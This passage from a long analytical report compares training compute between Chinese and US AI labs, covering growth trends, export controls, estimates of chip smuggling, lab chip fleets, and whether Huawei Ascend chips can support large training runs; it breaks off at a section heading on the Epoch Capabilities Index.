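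### Epoch AI's growth estimates

Comparing single runs gives erratic results, so Epoch AI fitted trends to many models. It split the models in its database as of January 7, 2025 into those developed in China and all others. It selected the models that were among their group's ten largest when released, then kept only language and multimodal models released since 2018. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

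Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time, where a straight line means growth by a constant factor each year. The fit could include one breakpoint, a date at which the growth rate changes. Epoch AI decided whether to include a breakpoint using a statistical criterion that rewards a closer fit and penalises added complexity.

For the Chinese models, the preferred fit has a breakpoint in October 2021, after which compute grew 2.9-fold a year. The other models grew 4.8-fold a year, with no breakpoint. At those rates, the ratio between the two trends increases by a factor of

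$$\frac{4.8}{2.9} \approx 1.66$$

each year. Different choices in the analysis make the gap grow more slowly:

| Version | Chinese growth per year | Other growth per year | Yearly increase in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit | 2.9-fold | 4.8-fold | 66% |
| Fit chosen by the statistical criterion alone | 3.5-fold | 4.3-fold | 23% |
| Largest run at each date only | 3.1-fold | 4.2-fold | 35% |

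Chinese compute grows more slowly in all three versions, which is good evidence that the gap was widening before 2025. How fast it was widening is much less certain. Over three years, a 66% yearly increase makes the ratio 4.5 times as large, while a 23% yearly increase nearly doubles it.

Epoch AI also calculated that the Chinese trend would take about two years at 2.9-fold annual growth, or 1.5 years at 3.5-fold, to reach the other trend's January 2025 level. These forward-looking lags imply a compute ratio of about 8 ($2.9^2$) or 6.5 ($3.5^{1.5}$). Measured backward, as the time since the other trend was at the Chinese level, the lag is about 16 months, given a ratio of 8.4 and growth of 4.8-fold a year.

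These ratios are higher than the two- to fourfold ratio between the largest single runs at the end of 2024, probably because GLM-4 and Doubao-pro used much more compute than most other large Chinese runs, so a trend through many models lies below them.

If both trends from the preferred fit had continued, the ratio would have reached about 18 by July 2026. That is close to the actual ratio of 23 between Grok 4 and Kimi K3, so the mid-2026 gap can be explained without a further slowdown in China. Versions of the fit in which the trends diverge more slowly give about 9 to 13. The comparison is rough because it sets trends across many models against one training run from each side.

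Epoch AI revisited the question in April 2026 and judged that the gap in training compute had grown, "though not dramatically so", and guessed with low confidence that the gap in overall compute hadn't changed much. The first judgement fits the regression fairly well, since a 66% yearly increase would not quite have doubled the ratio in the 15 months after January 2025. It fits the largest single runs less well, but Epoch AI suspects that Doubao-pro, like the Grok models, was inefficient for its size, which would make those runs a poor guide.

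### Did the controls widen the gap?

The dates don't support the conclusion that US restrictions on chip exports caused Chinese growth to slow. The breakpoint in October 2021 came ten months before the notices to Nvidia and AMD and a year before the first rule. Choosing the fit by the statistical criterion alone moves the breakpoint back to April 2021. Epoch AI doesn't attribute the change to export controls.

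Earlier US restrictions probably had little effect on Chinese labs' training runs. In 2020, for example, the first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei, but Chinese labs could still buy Nvidia's best chips in 2021. A simpler explanation for at least part of the slowdown is that Chinese developers had been catching up from a low base. The preferred fit implies that the ratio was only about 1.6 in October 2021. Once they were that close, their training compute couldn't keep growing much faster than everyone else's, although this doesn't explain why it then grew more slowly.

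The regression also can't rule out that the controls slowed growth again later. Epoch AI allowed at most one breakpoint per group, so a second slowdown in 2023 or 2024 would have appeared only as a lower average growth rate after 2021.

January 2025 was too early to see much effect from the controls. Chinese labs could legally buy H800s, which matched the H100's 16-bit speed, until late 2023, and they were still training flagship models on them in 2025. The Bureau explained in its 2023 rule that delaying the 2022 controls by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. Even so, it took about a year to close the loophole that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800.

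The controls are a more plausible cause of the gap after 2024. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take about five months to complete a training run of Grok-3's size. A Chinese lab restricted to H20s would need about 670,000 of them to finish in the same time. A Chinese lab therefore had almost no chance of matching xAI with chips that were still legal to buy.

A Chinese lab might still not have tried a run that large. All the US labs could buy H100s freely, but only xAI and perhaps OpenAI had completed one by February 2025. Grok 4 cost roughly $500 million to train, which would be a large risk for a start-up like Moonshot, even if ByteDance or Alibaba could afford it.

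RAND adds that export controls should affect final training runs the least, because a lab short of chips can still put most of them into one important model and cut back on experiments and serving. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 chips. Six months on the same chips would have allowed a run about three times as large, so the size of the run was at least partly DeepSeek's choice. The controls may therefore have done more harm to the labs' other work than the slowly growing gap in final runs suggests.

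McGuire reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in December 2025. This is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to advertise a weakness. But a lab can lack computing power because it can't buy chips or because it can't afford enough of them, and the spending gap has also widened. According to McGuire, US cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs expected this to rise to nine times by 2027.

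McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get the chips to fill larger data centers. If so, the controls caused the difference in spending. If Chinese companies would have spent much less anyway, because of lower revenue or more cautious investors, then part of the gap would exist without any controls. The offer of H200s could have helped settle this by showing how many chips Chinese companies would buy when allowed to. But the Chinese government apparently discouraged the purchases, so the low sales are weak evidence of what the companies wanted.

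## How much computing power do Chinese labs have?

China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, or somewhat more if you count the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. The size of a training run depends less on that total than on how many chips a single lab can gather and how many of them it can spare for the run. According to an unconfirmed transcript, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips in May 2026. OpenAI was probably using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

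A lab also needs chips for experiments and for serving users. Suppose it trains one flagship model a year, uses a tenth of its chip time for the final run and achieves 35% utilisation. It would need about 20,000 H100s for a run the size of Kimi K3's (2.2e25 FLOP) and about 460,000 for one the size of Grok 4's (5e26 FLOP).

### The national total

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected a roughly threefold gap in the number of AI chips by the end of 2025, with 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China. Chip counts understate the gap in computing power because the American chips are faster on average.

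To compare fleets of different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up the supply in this unit:

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
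| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Use of chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first three rows cover chips inside China and total about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers have supplied worldwide. That share is close to Epoch AI's 10%, though ChinaTalk took much of its sales data from Epoch AI. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to the table's total, but only 800,000 if it is for 8-bit arithmetic.

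### Legal purchases

Legal purchases are the best-documented source of chips, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s, plus a much smaller number of AMD chips. These figures exclude pending orders for the H200.

The H800s were the most useful of these for training. A single lab with all 116,000 could have matched Grok-3's training compute in a little over four months at 35% utilisation, but no lab had close to that many. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of the total.

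The H20s add up to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but this figure understates their value for serving users. A lab that can serve its users on H20s can keep its faster chips for training.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the compute in China at the median and more than half at the upper end.

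One of Epoch AI's two estimates of smuggled computing power starts with chips leaving legal channels. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, with computing power equal to 282,000 H100s. Two cases make up almost 90% of that computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks accounted for only about 86,000.

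Epoch AI reduced the total from these cases because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, using a median detection rate of 25%. That rate is partly based on how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

For the other method, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in the Chinese grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). It added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a vendor and got a median of 700,000. The final estimate averages the two sets of simulations, with more weight on the first.

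The two results are close, but they aren't independent, because some of the same sellers appear in both. The detection rate is also little more than an educated guess, and lowering it from 80% to 10% would multiply the first estimate by eight. ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 isn't independent either, because both studies build on a 2024 model from the Center for a New American Security, another think tank. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

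Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't rely on detected cases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The 660,000 figure already includes an allowance for undetected smuggling, so these chips are not additional to it. Some of the gap could have legitimate causes, such as differences in how the two countries record goods that only pass through Malaysia.

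Authorities have caught far less than this. Malaysian customs seized 30 servers worth about $12.2 million in October 2026, which the sender had declared as electrical components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The US nonprofit C4ADS (2026) searched procurement and trade records. The largest flow it documented through Southeast Asia was worth only $13.4 million over several years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS warned that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

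A more recent allegation would raise the estimate. In November 2026, The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. That is almost five times as many as Epoch AI's database attributes to Megaspeed. Reuters couldn't verify the report. The report valued the shipments at $7.5 billion or more, well above the $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports that C4ADS gives for Megaspeed from 2022 to 2025. If the report is right, other importers, later shipments or black-market prices would have to account for the difference.

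Smuggled chips may add little to the largest training runs, because Nvidia won't service them and many sales are small. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, while another described an order for 2,000. The larger order would be enough for a cluster like the one DeepSeek used for V3, but a lab would need many such orders to match the cluster used for Grok 4.

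### Chips abroad

Chinese companies can generally use advanced chips in foreign data centers legally, as long as the chips stay there. ChinaTalk estimates that this provides about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than any other source of compute in its table. It added up estimates for known sites, most of them in Southeast Asia, and scaled up the total to account for unknown sites. The biggest uncertainty comes from a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle.

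Cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, so the true figure is very uncertain. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This argument seems weak, since delays matter much less between a cluster and the engineers who control it than between the chips inside it. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and take them home. A more plausible obstacle, suggested by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, is that China restricts the export of user data. The foreign chips are also spread over many sites,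 and a training run mostly has to fit into one site.

### What single labs have

The largest US labs each have computing power on the scale of a country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what they were using in December 2025, counting rented chips and all purposes from research to serving users:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
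| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI alone was using about as much compute as ChinaTalk counts inside China. No comparable estimates seem to exist for ByteDance or Alibaba, which probably have some of the largest Chinese chip fleets. Epoch AI noted that both placed large orders for Nvidia's export-grade chips. Both also have data center projects in Southeast Asia. In 2026, Chinese authorities exempted them and Tencent from the restrictions on buying American chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Alibaba also designs its own chips. ChinaTalk estimates that it has sold about 470,000, but together they have only about as much computing power as 70,000 H100s.

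ByteDance may therefore have enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Under the earlier assumptions, such a run would require 460,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 16% of ChinaTalk's total for China, a share that one very large company could plausibly hold. But ByteDance also needs chips for TikTok and its other products, and its chips are probably of several types and spread across several countries.

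Moonshot is much smaller, and its chip count isn't public either. Training its K3 model, a run of 2.2e25 FLOP, would take about 8,000 H100s three months at 35% utilisation. That is a rough minimum for Moonshot's total, because it also needed chips to run experiments and serve users.

Spending figures are better for two of the smaller companies, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), because they published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. The following breakdown also comes from Epoch AI, which took Anthropic's figures from press reports based partly on projections:

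| Company | Period | R&D compute | Serving users | Share for serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Z.ai was spending at a rate of about $380 million a year. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so Z.ai was roughly two years behind by this measure. The gap has probably grown since then, as Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Chinese labs will have trouble matching this from their own income, because the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

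At annual rates, Anthropic spent about 18 times as much as Z.ai on compute overall but only 11 times as much on R&D compute. The R&D gap is smaller because Z.ai had few users to serve. If Z.ai becomes more popular, it will have to buy more chips or use some of its research chips to serve users.

### The DeepSeek transcript

The most specific claims about a Chinese lab's chips come from a purported transcript of an online meeting that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held with investors in May 2026. The document began circulating in July. Zhang reports that, according to the document, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

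The transcript is still unconfirmed, and The Low Down, a newsletter that translated parts of it, describes the source as an unofficial recording. The text apparently came from speech recognition, which would explain why one term appears as both "MILES" and "MIS". Speech recognition could also have garbled the numbers. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because online reports of the comments had frustrated Liang. This suggests that at least some of the comments were real, but it doesn't confirm any particular figure.

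The fleet size is believable given what DeepSeek has trained. With 20,000 H100s at 35% utilisation, DeepSeek could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in 16 days. It released V4-Pro in April, before it had all of these chips, but 5,000 of them could have pre-trained it in about nine weeks. Matching Grok 4's training compute would take all 20,000 more than two years. "H-series" is vague, though, and if many of the chips were H20s, the fleet would be much weaker for training.

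Liang's reported ratio of one-twentieth of US computing power makes more sense for individual training runs or for an earlier date than for whole fleets in December 2025. Twenty times DeepSeek's 20,000 is 400,000, fewer than even xAI had that month, and OpenAI's fleet was 87 times the size of DeepSeek's.

The broadest claim in the transcript is that computing power explains every difference between DeepSeek and its US rivals, including differences in talent and model ability. Other parts of the transcript contradict this. In the excerpts from The Low Down, Liang says that the gap in post-training is mainly in high-quality labelled data, and that neither money nor chips limit how fast DeepSeek can catch up there. He also had a reason to emphasise the shortage of computing power, because he was speaking to investors whose money would partly go towards chips.

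Liang also complained that too many Chinese companies are building foundation models, which spreads resources thin, and predicted that three or four would remain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, likewise argues that the compute available to a single project matters most. It estimated that in 2024 Google had about 15% of the world's advanced AI compute, while DeepSeek had barely 1%. If several Chinese labs merged or shared their chips, the largest Chinese training run could grow a lot without new chip imports.

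### How much goes into final runs

Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. They matched spending to models that came out a quarter later, because labs pay for compute before release. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs | OpenAI's R&D spending ÷ company's | OpenAI's final runs ÷ company's |
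|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 1 | 1 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 23 | 18 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 35 | 15 |

(MiniMax's $141 million covers twelve months, while the almost identical figure in the earlier table covers nine. One of the two periods is probably wrong.)

Comparing only final runs understates OpenAI's lead over MiniMax by more than half, because MiniMax put a larger share of its R&D compute spending into final runs. This may be because MiniMax could learn from its rivals which methods work and skip some experiments. But Z.ai, which was also catching up, had a share close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, and OpenAI's lead in final runs rises to about 28-fold.

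Comparing final runs can also overstate the gap in R&D compute. If a US lab used 22.6% of its R&D compute on final runs and a Chinese lab used 12.3%, a tenfold gap in R&D compute would look like an 18-fold gap in final runs. MiniMax spent slightly more than Z.ai on final runs, even though Z.ai spent about 50% more on R&D compute.

These comparisons are in dollars, and a dollar may buy different amounts of computing in the two countries. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that US restrictions had made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If so, a tenfold gap in spending would mean a 16-fold gap in computing power. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, so final runs make up a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

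The low share for final runs may explain why Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters, even if it spent all its new funding, about $7.4 billion, on computing power. Training such a model on 96 trillion tokens would take 4.6e26 FLOP, which would cost only about $740 million at $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation. But if final runs are a tenth of R&D compute, developing the model would cost about $7.4 billion in total. The exact match is a coincidence, since the token count and price are assumptions, but the claim is much more believable for the whole research program than for one run.

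## Can Chinese labs train large models on Chinese chips?

Chinese labs have trained models on Chinese chips using about 1e25 FLOP each. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on its own Ascend chips in 2025, using 1.1e25 FLOP. In June 2026, Meituan announced that it had trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. That run used about 1.0e25 FLOP. Both runs used about as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

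Matching Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would be far harder. A run of that size would take more than five months, even with every top-end chip that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Why training is harder than serving users

A model serving users writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the active parameters from memory at each step, so speed depends largely on memory bandwidth. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, is due in late 2026 and will read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, slightly faster than an H100. Training processes many tokens for every read, so its speed depends more on arithmetic. Epoch AI puts the 950DT's arithmetic speed at about half the H100's.

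Older Ascend chips also don't support FP8, the 8-bit format DeepSeek trains in, which can represent both very large and very small numbers. These include the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek has run finished models on 910Cs by converting the models to 8-bit integers. Training with integers is much riskier because some corrections to the model are thousands of times smaller than others, and evenly spaced integers would round the small ones to zero. A lab using 910Cs would normally train in 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower. The newer 950 series supports FP8.

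Chips in a training run also have to exchange results at every step, so one slow chip can hold up thousands of others. If a chip breaks, the lab may have to restart the run from its last saved state. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average. A cluster of 2,048 chips, like the one DeepSeek used for V3, would have a failure about every 21 hours, while a cluster of 50,000 would have one about every 53 minutes. When a lab serves users, it runs many independent copies of the model, so a failure affects only one copy.

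Huawei's software makes it harder to train large models on its chips. Epoch AI considers Huawei's programming platform, CANN, far less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Cunningham estimates how many Ascend chips it takes to match one Nvidia GB300, a chip from the Blackwell generation:

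| What is compared | Ascend chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Peak arithmetic in the same number format | about 5 |
| Serving users | 3 to 5 |
| Training | 8 to 10 |

The training ratio comes from a model of the hardware, not from a side-by-side test. It is higher than the arithmetic ratio because Cunningham expects Huawei clusters to lose more time to communication, failures and restarts.

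### What Meituan has disclosed about LongCat-2.0

Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card confirms the inputs behind the estimate of 1.0e25 FLOP, which are about 48 billion active parameters (out of 1.6 trillion) and more than 35 trillion training tokens.

*训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, gives "more than 30 trillion" tokens instead, which would mean at least 8.6e24 FLOP. The title of Shen's *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (2026) is correct if size means total parameters, but Pangu Ultra apparently took slightly more compute to train.

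Meituan hasn't named the chipmaker. According to eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0*, Meituan's English launch post mentions "over 50K AI ASICs" (chips designed for one kind of work) but never uses the words "domestic" or "Chinese". The announcement that 杨 covers, however, describes the cluster as domestic. It also mentions HCCL, Huawei's library for communication between chips, so the chips are very probably Huawei Ascends.

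It is less clear which Ascend chip Meituan used. Meituan said its chips had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. Cunningham takes this to rule out the 910C, which has 128, and suggests the older 910B, which has 64. However, Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), an unverified summary of Meituan's account, describes groups of up to 48 tightly linked machines. With eight chips each, 48 machines would hold 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which uses 910Cs. A 910C contains two processor dies, so Meituan may have counted each die, with its 64 gigabytes, as one chip. In that case, the cluster would have had only about 25,000 complete 910Cs. This is speculative, but it would reconcile the reported memory with the size of the groups.

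### How long the run took

Cunningham estimates that the run took about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips of the 910B class. The estimate assumes 30% utilisation and that, because of failures and restarts, the cluster made progress only 40% to 75% of the time.

The 33-day figure appears to use the top of that uptime range. At 30% utilisation and 75% uptime, it implies a peak speed of about 310 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly the same as an A100's. This is believable for a 910B. With 40% uptime, the chips would need a peak of about 580 trillion to finish as quickly. Keeping the peak at 310 trillion and varying the other two assumptions gives these durations:

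| Utilisation | Days at 75% uptime | Days at 40% uptime |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 93 |
| 30% | 33 | 62 |
| 40% | 25 | 46 |

Huawei reported the 30% utilisation figure for a carefully tuned run in the Pangu Ultra family on about 6,000 Ascend chips. LongCat's cluster had eight times as many chips, and utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow, so 30% could be too high for LongCat.

Meituan's figures provide a better check. 杨 gives a steady training speed of more than 1 trillion tokens a day. At that speed, 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. If "steady" excludes interruptions and the cluster ran 75% of the time, the whole run would have taken up to 47 days. Tabbit's summary gives "more than a month", which fits either reading. Both figures come from Meituan, so they don't independently confirm that the run happened as described, but they make 33 days a reasonable estimate.

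The model card's "millions of accelerator-hours" can't be taken literally, since 33 days on 50,000 chips is about 40 million accelerator-hours. Finishing in 10 million accelerator-hours would have required each chip to average about 280 trillion useful operations per second, or 90% of an A100's peak.

At 1 trillion tokens a day, each of Meituan's chips performed about 67 trillion useful operations per second. Each of DeepSeek's Nvidia H800s averaged about 340 trillion while training V3. So 50,000 of Meituan's chips did about as much training work as 10,000 H800s would.

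Meituan reports that it never had to roll the model back to an earlier state and had no unrecoverable jumps in the loss. To catch hidden errors, its engineers used operations that always give the same result for the same input, and checked for randomly flipped bits. According to Tabbit, linking the machines in groups of 48 increased training speed by about 30%.

杨 credits Meituan's team with reducing daily failures by at least 70% and improving utilisation 1.5-fold, while Cunningham credits Huawei with the same improvements. Neither gives the starting values, so the final failure rate and utilisation are unknown. Meituan hasn't published the run's exact duration or the time lost to saving and restarting it.

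Finishing such a run doesn't guarantee a leading model. Cunningham reports that third-party benchmarks put LongCat-2.0 near Google's lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. That result could reflect Meituan's data and training methods as much as the chips.

Z.ai has also trained its image generator, GLM-Image, on Huawei hardware. This is useful evidence that companies other than Huawei can train models with its software. But image generators are usually much smaller than flagship language models, so it provides little evidence about whether labs can synchronise tens of thousands of Huawei chips.

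### Did DeepSeek pre-train V4 on Huawei chips?

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend chips. Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support V4. This support only means customers can run the finished model on Huawei's hardware. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training, according to Cunningham, but Huawei didn't specify which stage in its statement.

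Post-training is the most likely use for Chinese chips in training large models. Most of the work in reinforcement learning resembles serving users and can run on separate copies of the model. Cunningham concludes that the 16,000 Ascend chips DeepSeek reportedly received could handle much of its post-training while also serving its current users.

DeepSeek probably pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips, though this remains unconfirmed. Pre-training on Ascend chips would have been possible, since V4-Pro's pre-training took about as much compute as LongCat's, and 16,000 chips as fast as Meituan's could have finished it in about three and a half months. But Huawei began mass-producing the 950 series only in early 2026, too late for a model released that April, so DeepSeek would have needed thousands of older chips. It would also have had to solve the problems that stopped the R2 run. Cunningham's impression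 is that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

### How many chips Huawei can make

A 50,000-chip cluster is a small part of Huawei's production. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are much slower, they total only 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

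The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production in 2026 by working out how much memory it can get from each source:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
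| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign memory |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory. A teardown of the 910C also found processor dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI expects the foreign memory stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The smuggling estimates are speculative, but even if smuggling brought in ten times as much memory as China supplied to Huawei in 2028, Huawei's output that year would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

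Huawei could still supply enough chips for one large training program. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model of Kimi K3's size in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could do it in about five days. Including experiments and post-training, the program would need 50,000 to 100,000 950-class chips for much of a year. That is 5% to 9% of the 950-series chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

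At the same speed, 50,000 chips would take almost three years to complete a training run of Grok 4's size. Using all 320,000 of the year's expected 950DTs would shorten that to a little over five months and leave none for other customers. A lab could add slower 950PRs, but their limited memory bandwidth makes them less suitable.

Labs can also use chips from other Chinese manufacturers, such as Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025. Labs can't easily combine different makers' chips in one training run, because the chips differ in software, number formats and connections. But they can use the other chips for experiments and for serving users, and save Huawei's Ascends for the main run.

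### Horinger and a gigawatt-scale site

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how much computing power the company can put in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that the site grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. The August 2026 figure is about 7% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

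At 30% utilisation and 75% uptime, the site could train a model of K3's size in about two weeks and one of Grok 4's size in about ten and a half months. These figures assume all of its chips can work on one run. But the chips are a mix of 910Bs and 910Cs, in several buildings across two zones, so a single run might use only some of them.

Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents for each megawatt its computers use. At that ratio, a site whose computers use a gigawatt, the scale reported for Z.ai, would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That would let a lab train a Grok 4-sized model every year and still have chips for running experiments and serving users. But filling the site with Ascend chips would take more than half of Huawei's 2026 output, so a large power connection wouldn't mean that Z.ai had the chips to use it.

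### Can larger systems and cheap power compensate?

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them closely together. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 910C chips at full speed, compared with 72 chips in one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks. A 910C has about 80% of an H100's 16-bit speed, so on paper the whole Huawei system equals about 300 H100s, while the 72 Blackwell chips equal about 180.

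The advantage disappears if Cunningham's training ratio of 8 to 10 Ascends per GB300 is right. A CloudMatrix's 384 chips would then do the training work of 38 to 48 GB300s, or about half to two-thirds of a rack. They would draw about 550 kilowatts, compared with 140 for a full rack, so the same amount of training would take roughly six to seven times as much power. For one CloudMatrix to match one rack, the ratio would have to fall to about 5.

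Large linked systems help with mixture-of-experts models, because Huawei can spread the experts over more chips and use their combined memory. Meituan's reported 30% gain from linking its machines is probably evidence of this. Huawei is preparing a system with up to 8,192 chips, but Epoch AI says its distant chips have to share connections, so they can't all communicate at full speed. The system's performance will depend on how well the software keeps most communication between neighbouring chips.

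Better software could therefore narrow the gap more than size could. As more Chinese labs train on Ascends, they will find problems that Huawei can fix, much as American labs helped Nvidia improve CUDA. If utilisation rose from 30% to 45% with nothing else changing, the training ratio would fall from 8–10 to about 5–7.

Cheap electricity matters less because chips and buildings cost much more. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run Horinger's computers continuously would cost about $150 million a year. Epoch AI puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, so free electricity would save only about 2% of that amount each year.

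Plentiful electricity can't replace the memory Huawei needs to make more chips. This weakens even the better version of the argument, that China has enough power to run many inefficient chips while American companies have to wait for power connections. At Horinger's ratio, Huawei's entire 2026 output would need only about 1.8 gigawatts. Electricity could become more useful towards 2028, when Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to have grown and the weakness of each chip to matter more. Huawei could then make more chips, and its customers would need the power to run them.

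## How far behind are Chinese models in capability?

The best Chinese models are roughly half a year behind the best US ones in general capability, compared with about three years in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the capability gap has averaged seven months since 2023, and a US government evaluation in spring 2026 estimated it at eight. Estimates of how far Kimi K3 is behind range from one month to more than five, mostly because the capability indexes used give different weights to different abilities.

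### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

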